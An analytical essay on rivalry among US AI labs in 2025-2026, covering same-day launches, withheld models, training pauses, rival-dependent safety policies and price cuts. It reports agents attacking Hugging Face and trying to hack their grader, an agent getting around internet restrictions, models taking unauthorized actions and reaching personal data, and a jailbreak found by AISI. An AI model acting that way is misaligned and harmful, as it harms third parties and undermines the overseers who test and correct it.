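An American company prompted each of these three code reds: OpenAI in 2022, Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. None of the accounts names a Chinese lab as a cause. But OpenAI has reacted to Chinese competition at other times. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

A single owner of OpenAI and Google would have had little reason to hurry GPT-5.2, because it would already have been selling Gemini 3. It might still have moved staff to ChatGPT if ChatGPT's users were unhappy, but it would have had less reason to postpone advertising. MacRumors noted that ads could push users to other chatbots, and after a merger, Gemini would no longer be a rival's product. A merger of just OpenAI and Anthropic would have prevented the alarm of 2026 but left Google as a competitor in 2025.

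## Same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day at least twice in 2026, on 5 February and 22 September. Companies that release models this often will sometimes share a date by accident, so a shared date alone doesn't show that they were racing. The February launches are better evidence of racing than the September ones because Anthropic reportedly moved its launch by a few minutes, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

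### 5 February, minute by minute

Claude Opus 4.6 was an upgrade to what Anthropic called its smartest model. It was better at coding than its predecessor and could also run financial analyses and produce spreadsheets and presentations. GPT-5.3-Codex was a more specialized model for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The most precise account of the timing is secondhand. According to ForkLog's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic with the Release of GPT-5.3 Codex*, both companies had picked the same date and time, reportedly 10 a.m. Pacific, and Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This account fits poorly with the article's headline, because if OpenAI had already chosen that time, its launch was not a response to Anthropic's.

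Other reports disagree about the order. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* says the two launches happened at "the exact same moment". The Biggish's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tops benchmarks, claims it helped build itself* says OpenAI launched some minutes earlier, but also that OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide exactly with Anthropic's. Both date the launches to a Wednesday, although 5 February was a Thursday, so neither is reliable on the exact timing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives the date but not the time.

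The best firsthand evidence comes from programmers commenting that day in the Hacker News forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026). One wrote that Anthropic had rushed its release out before 10 a.m. Another wondered whether Sam Altman had seen the Opus announcement and messaged someone a minute later. Two others put the gap at 30 minutes or less. These comments fit ForkLog's account and contradict The Biggish's. Anthropic almost certainly went first, probably by about 15 minutes.

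The user who noticed Anthropic's early start guessed that the company wanted to avoid a comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well a model works through a computer's command line, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's previous coding model. Anthropic could claim the lead over OpenAI on that test for a few minutes, before GPT-5.3-Codex came out with a score of 77.3%. However, Anthropic could probably have left that score out of a 10 a.m. announcement too, because OpenAI had not yet published it. A wish to be first would explain the early start equally well.

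If ForkLog is right, Anthropic knew when OpenAI planned to launch. Moving a launch to just before a rival's without knowing the rival's plans is much harder than picking the same day by accident. Even the same hour could be a coincidence, since 10 a.m. Pacific is a popular time for technology announcements. ForkLog doesn't explain how Anthropic could have known, but labs often brief reporters and give some customers early access, so a launch time can easily leak.

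The move shows almost nothing about the speed of development, though. Anthropic had finished Opus 4.6 and written a 212-page system card, and 15 minutes is too short for meaningful extra testing. The move probably gained little publicity either. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* argues that reactions based on benchmark scores barely mattered for these two releases, because users could no longer feel the differences as they once had.

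### Why that week, and how much testing

Both companies had a reason to launch that week unrelated to each other's models. They had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl, the most watched television event in the United States, on Sunday 8 February. OpenAI used its slot to promote the Codex app instead of ChatGPT, as the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted. A company about to advertise a coding product there would naturally want its newest coding model out by then.

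The advertisements were also part of the rivalry. Altman called Anthropic's campaign "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and Fortune (2026) described the rivalry as having spread from model performance to brand and trust. The Super Bowl can explain why both companies chose the same week, but not the same hour.

Anthropic's testing shows some signs of hurry. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate the model because of time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the danger that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. This matters more than the 15 minutes, because it concerns the weeks before the launch. But "time pressure" could refer to any deadline, and Wildeford doesn't connect it to OpenAI.

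OpenAI's system card was only 33 pages. GPT-5.3-Codex is a specialized model, which explains part of the difference, but thezvi thought most of the missing topics should still have applied. The card included outside tests. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors, and the UK's AI Security Institute took ten hours to find a single prompt that often got around the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

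The most specific complaint is that OpenAI broke its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied, and that the omission violated SB 53, a California AI safety law. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. According to thezvi, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model, although it had recognized ten months earlier that it needed a test for this. The clash of launch dates in February is therefore unlikely to explain why the test was missing.

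At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was available to paying subscribers wherever they could use Codex, but not through the API, which OpenAI said it was "working to safely enable". Four days later, Altman announced that the model was reaching the programming tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code. Safety work could therefore still delay access for others after OpenAI had announced the model and released it to subscribers.

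Altman also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped OpenAI ship the model itself much faster. The company's researchers used early versions to debug the training run and diagnose test results. If he was right, better tools sped up the release far more than any change to the launch time could have. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to build those tools, but a lab without rivals would want them too.

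### Three launches in September

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the two companies' main announcements over a busy summer, from 26 June to 29 September. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra two days later. Their next shared date was Tuesday 22 September, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5.

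The February account describes a company changing its plans, but there is no such account for either September clash. Fable 5.1 and Astra launched only two days apart, so Anthropic's launch could at most have affected OpenAI's choice of day. The only evidence of a reaction on 22 September is the shared date and the fact that both companies lowered their prices. Woolf reasonably infers that the two were reacting to each other's prices over the summer, but a company can do that without matching its rival's launch date.

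OpenAI followed GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, on 29 September. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a "dud" and says GPT-6.1 Sol performs about as well as Astra, which he confirmed in his own use. OpenAI also halved one of the new model's prices. The quick replacement suggests OpenAI may have released GPT-6 Sol before it was good enough.

OpenAI probably did not build GPT-6.1 Sol in response to complaints about GPT-6 Sol. A week is very little time to collect feedback, retrain a model, test it and prepare a launch, so most of the work on GPT-6.1 Sol must have come before 22 September. OpenAI's naming system also suggests this. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that models numbered 6.1 may share training data or personality. OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Terra as well, so GPT-6.1 Sol looks more like the first model in a new family than a rushed fix for GPT-6 Sol.

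This makes the release of GPT-6 Sol harder to explain, because OpenAI probably knew that a better model was close. It may have expected GPT-6.1 Sol to take longer, or wanted to offer customers a cheaper model immediately. It may also have wanted something to announce when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, if it knew the date. Only the last explanation involves timing the release to match Anthropic's, and no insider has supported it. Woolf's criticism also concerns how well GPT-6 Sol worked, and a model can undergo every safety test and still disappoint. The quick replacement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI hurried development and no evidence that it skipped testing.

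### How often chance would produce a shared day

Suppose two labs independently pick their release days at random from a period of D working days. If one lab picks N days and the other picks M, they will share N × M ÷ D days on average. The chance that they share none is the number of ways to choose M days from the D − N days the first lab did not use, divided by the number of ways to choose M days from all D.

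Woolf's timeline has six dates for OpenAI and five for Anthropic, in a period with about 66 working days. If the dates fell at random among those days, the companies would share 0.45 days on average (6 × 5 ÷ 66), with a 39% chance of sharing at least one. But three of the dates had only price changes. Without them, each company has four launch days, and the chance falls to 23%.

Five of the eight launches fell on a Tuesday, which makes coincidence more plausible than if all working days were equally likely. If each company had kept its own mix of weekdays but picked the weeks at random, the chance of a shared day would have been about 44%. That figure is slightly too high, because the two launches on 22 September account for two of the five Tuesdays, but a single shared Tuesday in three months is still unremarkable.

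OpenAI and Anthropic had four launch days each, so about 1.2 pairs of launches would fall within two working days of each other by chance. There were three such pairs, two in September and one in late June, when Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 5 two working days after GPT-5.6. Three or more would occur by chance somewhat more than one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of a connection.

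A full year gives a better test, but the result depends on what counts as a release. A reasonable rule is to count the days on which a company first announces a new language model or version, leaving out price changes, apps and wider access to existing models. From October 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI had at least twelve such days, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic had at least eight, for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, a model in April, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

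These minimum counts exclude smaller models, so the table also includes higher counts, assuming 250 working days in the year.

| Release days (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Average number of shared days | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | 0.38 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 and 15 | 0.90 | 62% | 22% |
| 20 and 20 | 1.60 | 82% | 49% |

OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day at least twice in 2026. Using the minimum counts of release days, this would happen by chance in only one year in twenty. The probability rises to about one in eight if the companies released models only from Tuesday to Thursday, or to almost one in two if each had 20 release days. A shared date is also more likely to turn up among five labs, which form ten pairs, than between two chosen in advance.

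Dating launches by availability rather than announcement can also change which ones fall on the same day. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but released it to the public on Thursday 9 July, the same day as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Platformer also says the main question about new models had lately been whether the Trump administration would allow anyone to use them. If officials clear two models at about the same time, the companies may release them together without either reacting to the other.

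Launches a week apart are even weaker evidence. If a rival has twelve release days a year, there is about a 42% chance that at least one falls within five working days of any given date. Opus 4.5 came out within a week of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Gemini 3. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, called it an attempt to retake the lead in coding. That may well have been Anthropic's aim, but the dates alone are little evidence of it.

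### When rivals choose the same date

Film distributors have a similar problem. In *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (2010), the economist Liran Einav studied how they choose opening dates. In his model, distributors choose in sequence, and each has some information that its rivals lack. Holiday weekends attract larger audiences, so distributors favor the same dates, but films that open together compete for viewers. Einav found that distributors released too many films on big holiday weekends, and that moving some films by a week or two would increase box office revenue.

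A simple example shows why they might not move. Suppose a film opening alone earns $100 million on an ordinary weekend and $130 million on a holiday weekend, and sharing a weekend reduces each film's revenue by a fifth. If two films open on the holiday, each earns $104 million, and neither distributor wants to switch to the ordinary weekend and earn only $100 million. Yet the two films earn $208 million together, when they could have earned $230 million by opening on different weekends. If sharing reduced each film's revenue by a third instead, each would earn about $87 million on the holiday, and one distributor would gain by moving.

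Rivals therefore release close together when a date is valuable enough to make up for the competition, and spread out otherwise. The week of the Super Bowl is valuable in much the same way as a holiday weekend. No comparable event explains 22 September, so chance or a reaction to the rival is a more likely explanation.

Accidental clashes are also more likely among AI labs than among film distributors, because labs usually keep launch dates secret until the last moment. Distributors usually announce theirs well in advance, so rivals can avoid them. A Hacker News user called minimaxir, which is also the name of Woolf's website, said in the February thread that labs used to coordinate to avoid making major announcements on the same day, but he gave no examples.

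In February, Anthropic moved its launch by 15 minutes, which changed only which lab went first. A company that wanted to avoid competing for attention would have moved its launch by days. In light of Einav's model, this choice suggests that Anthropic thought it was better to share the day than miss it, or even that a direct comparison would help. Both labs had strong results to promote. GPT-5.3-Codex was well ahead on Terminal-Bench, while Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, against 64.7% for OpenAI's model.

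No account of these two dates cites a foreign lab's launch as a reason for the timing, so this kind of rivalry would probably continue if only the United States had frontier labs. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would end it. The merged company would have had little reason to sell GPT-6 Sol for a week if GPT-6.1 Sol was almost ready. Customers might wait slightly longer for some models, because the company could delay a finished model to avoid overshadowing another.

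## Models delayed or withheld in 2026 despite rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all delayed or withheld models in 2026 while competitors kept launching, so rivalry did not force labs to release every finished model as soon as they could sell it. Some of these decisions kept a finished model from customers, which gives up sales immediately. Others interrupted or postponed training, which delays a later model and is much harder for outsiders to confirm. How much a lab loses also depends on whether it has another good model to sell in the meantime.

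### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

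OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 during those months. Anthropic's customers could still use its Opus models, which were weaker than Mythos. The voluntary part of the delay was probably shorter than four months, because Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing Mythos anyway. Large models are expensive to run, which may have been another reason to start with few users.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents such decisions as sacrifices for Anthropic's mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

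Amodei also had an interest in describing the delay as costly, since he was about to offer shares in a company that advertises its caution. Still, Anthropic kept what may have been the world's best model off general sale for months, starting before the serious accidents of that summer. No case from 2026 is stronger evidence that a lab can hold back while its rivals carry on.

### Government clearance in the summer

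Anthropic released Mythos in June, and the White House then shut it down, according to The Next Web. The US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report citing Politico. Anthropic and the government had been in dispute for months. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations. A government restriction reduces a lab's sales, as a voluntary delay does, but it doesn't show that the lab was willing to wait.

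OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after announcing it, and the reason for the wait is less clear. Platformer suggested that government permission was the main question about new models that summer, so officials may have caused some of the delay, but OpenAI may also have needed more time itself.

The effect of government clearance on competition depends on which labs have to wait. OpenAI and Google gain an opening when the government restricts only Anthropic. If every US lab has to wait equally long, none loses ground to another, but Chinese labs can catch up with all of them.

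### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's delays followed an accident in July. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents went after targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Axios reported that the pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Among its rivals, xAI had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause is unlikely to have delayed it by more than a few weeks.

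OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its preparedness framework, and limited the model's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Customers could still buy it for programming or research, so OpenAI presumably kept most of the revenue an unrestricted release would have brought.

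On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and Woolf found it about as good as the existing Astra. Customers therefore got similar performance at a lower price, but not the better model OpenAI had planned to sell.

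The shelving also came at an awkward time for OpenAI, just after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Writing after Anthropic filed its S-1, Mowshowitz called Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol came out. He didn't mention GPT-6.1 Astra in that forecast, so OpenAI may have decided to skip that version.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. An agent that exceeds its instructions can delete a customer's files or break into someone else's computer, so a company could withhold it even if it cared little about wider risks. A single owner of all the US labs would have the same reason to withhold it.

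Around 25 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its added safeguards. It still released GPT-6.1 Sol a few days later.

Meta's case is the least informative. In September Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, so it still had a recent model. It also had less of a lead to protect. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Platformer that month that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had "opened a large gap with the next-best AIs". But a lab that is behind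 also has reasons to release quickly.

### Anthropic's delays from August to November

Anthropic was the second leading lab to disclose a training pause. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it had reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

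Anthropic gave more detail in its S-1, filed on 26 October. An error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

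Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The filing describes a postponed start, not the halt in training reported in the headline.

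On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One reason he gave was better alignment, meaning training the model to behave as its developers intend. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work. This probably sets Anthropic back more than the delay alone, because some of these people would otherwise have been making its models more capable.

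Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It already had new products to sell when it announced the pause, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches pointed out. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claims that the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, so it competes directly with Claude for programmers.

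Outsiders cannot easily check the training delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The S-1 makes it likely that Anthropic did postpone something, since the company is liable for false statements in it. But large technical projects often run late, and a company could describe an ordinary delay as voluntary.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

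OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take competitors into account. OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its preparedness framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause applies to any developer, so a Chinese release could also trigger it.

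One argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, OpenAI's restrictions on its own model prevent less harm and still drive away customers. But the clause also means one careless lab could lead others to lower their standards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, so the clause may change.

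Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for increasingly capable models, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* explains that the company instead sets safety goals, publishes them and grades its own progress.

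PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument is reasonable for one lab, but it does not produce a pause if every lab adopts it, because no two labs can each have a significant lead over the other. If OpenAI and Anthropic both followed this rule while their models were about equally good, neither would pause, even if both would have preferred a joint pause. The rule also limits how long a leader can wait. Suppose Anthropic were four months ahead and considered three months significant. If its rivals kept improving at the same rate, it could pause for only about one month before its lead became too small.

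Anthropic's behavior in 2026 didn't follow the new rule closely. The company dropped its pledge to pause in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it began holding back Mythos. In the autumn it delayed pretraining without claiming that it had a significant lead. These rules describe what a lab has promised and don't prevent it from being more cautious.

### What Anthropic will do alone

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that slower AI development might benefit the world, provided that its global peers agreed and the agreement was enforceable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A Fudan University analysis concluded that both American and Chinese labs would have to take part.

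In his September essay, Amodei divided the problem into three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic committed to taking alone, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

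He argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supported limits on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

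Anthropic raises similar concerns in its S-1. It warns that safety measures could slow it down, and refers to "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That description fits OpenAI as well as DeepSeek. The separate warning that Zhou summarized is about foreign competitors in less-regulated regions. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported.

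Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would do nothing on its own except admit evaluators. That conclusion became partly out of date with the November essay, in which Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable, except for safety research. This rule and the delay to pretraining apply regardless of what other labs do. Tech Trenches was skeptical but recognized this as a change from the June proposal. It also pointed out that Anthropic alone decides when it can end the delay.

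Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic thinks it can wait only if its competitors must wait too. The measure is rough because Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and may lengthen it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the rule is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, in which case the rule's 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

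Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei considers even a six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US labs, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest US rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead, compared with 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese labs. Anthropic should therefore expect OpenAI or Google to overtake it well before a Chinese company does.

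However, China may be closer than Amodei suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute cited by TechCentral.ie, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. These open models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

A merger of the US labs would make the 60-to-90-day wait easier to arrange. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and will need government support. A single owner could impose the wait on all the labs without an agreement between competitors, but it would still have to decide how much of its lead over China to give up.

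### Whether the delays show that rivalry is weak

These delays may mean that rivalry constrains labs less than their executives claim. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for months, and OpenAI shelved a flagship while a competitor had what Mowshowitz thought was the better model, yet neither lab collapsed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, when its training delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches cautions that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

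Caution can also help a lab compete for researchers. When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, competition for researchers gives labs a reason to improve safety, and a merger would weaken that reason as well as the pressure to hurry.

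The other reading is that the labs mostly paused only after something had gone wrong, and only briefly. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's pause that summer both followed unauthorized attacks by their own models. Amodei says he changed his mind about the pace of AI because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his appeal. Karpf therefore doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

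Mythos is an exception to the claim that labs acted only after accidents. Amodei says the delay to pretraining is another, but he announced it four months after the incidents that changed his mind, so they probably contributed to it. The claim that the delays were short is better supported. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several. The longest delay, for Mythos, affected sales rather than research, because Anthropic could keep using the model internally.

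In September, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Most of the 2026 cases fit that prediction. A lab that withholds a model loses revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one and keep up with its rivals. A lab that stops research risks falling behind, and none is known to have stopped all its research for even a week in 2026. Labs therefore seem to have considerable freedom over what they sell despite their rivalry, but much less over how fast they develop it.

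## The OpenAI and Anthropic price cuts of June to October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their prices repeatedly between June and October 2026. A coding task that cost $9.00 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June cost $2.40 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September. The two companies clearly paid attention to each other's prices, but rivalry between US labs explains only part of the fall. Chinese labs were also selling capable models very cheaply, and American models were becoming cheaper to run.

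### The sequence of cuts

Prices had been rising before the summer. OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, and twice as much for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. In June the investor Tunguz argued that AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. He thought cash was tight at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

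On 11 June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too. According to unnamed sources, one option was to lower token prices if Anthropic did, but OpenAI had not made a decision. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to show investors that they were winning customers.

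OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two weeks later in three sizes. Sol, the largest, cost as much as GPT-5.5. Terra, the middle size, cost half as much and had "competitive performance to GPT‑5.5", according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Luna was the smallest and cheapest. On 30 June Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory price that it planned to raise later.

OpenAI made the first cuts to existing models on 30 July, lowering Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for only three weeks, whereas labs often wait months before cutting a price. On 10 August Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent. This gave customers more certainty, because Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) distinguishes list prices from promotional ones, which apply only for a limited period.

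On 21 August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. The promotional price would last until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI later moved the end date to 30 November, and in late November its price page listed no price for the model after that date. A return to the old price would have affected few customers, since the newer GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output.

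### What one coding task cost

A coding agent works in many short steps, and at each step the model needs the whole conversation so far. The lab stores text the model has already processed and charges a discounted "cache read" price when the model uses it again. Suppose a task uses 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's June prices, the cached tokens cost $5.00, the new input $1.00 and the output $3.00, for a total of $9.00. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the same amounts cost $1.00, $0.40 and $1.00, for a total of $2.40, which is 73% less.

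The table gives the cost of this task at each price. The OpenAI prices come from the company's price pages and from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a notice on its developer forum. Woolf lists the Anthropic prices, except those for Haiku 5.5, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Cache read | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $9.00 |
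| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 | $4.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $1.80 |
| 30 June (permanent from 10 August) | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $3.40 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $8.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, after cut | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $3.60 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.36 |
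| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $6.80 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $9.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $4.80 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $3.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.17 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2.40 |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.17 |

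Prices are per million tokens. The cache price for Haiku 5.5 is based on Anthropic's maximum discount of 90%. The example excludes OpenAI's fee for storing text in the cache, which is 1.25 times the normal input price. If OpenAI charged that rate on all the new input, the task would cost $9.25 in June and $2.50 in September, so the percentage saved would hardly change.

Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. In this example they are 97% of the tokens but only 56% of the June bill, because output costs 60 times as much per token. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept Fable 5's input and output prices and cut the cache price from $1 to 25 cents. Woolf calculates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for coding agents, but the cost of the example task falls by only 44%, from $17.00 to $9.50. An agent would have to write very little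 to save as much as Woolf suggests.

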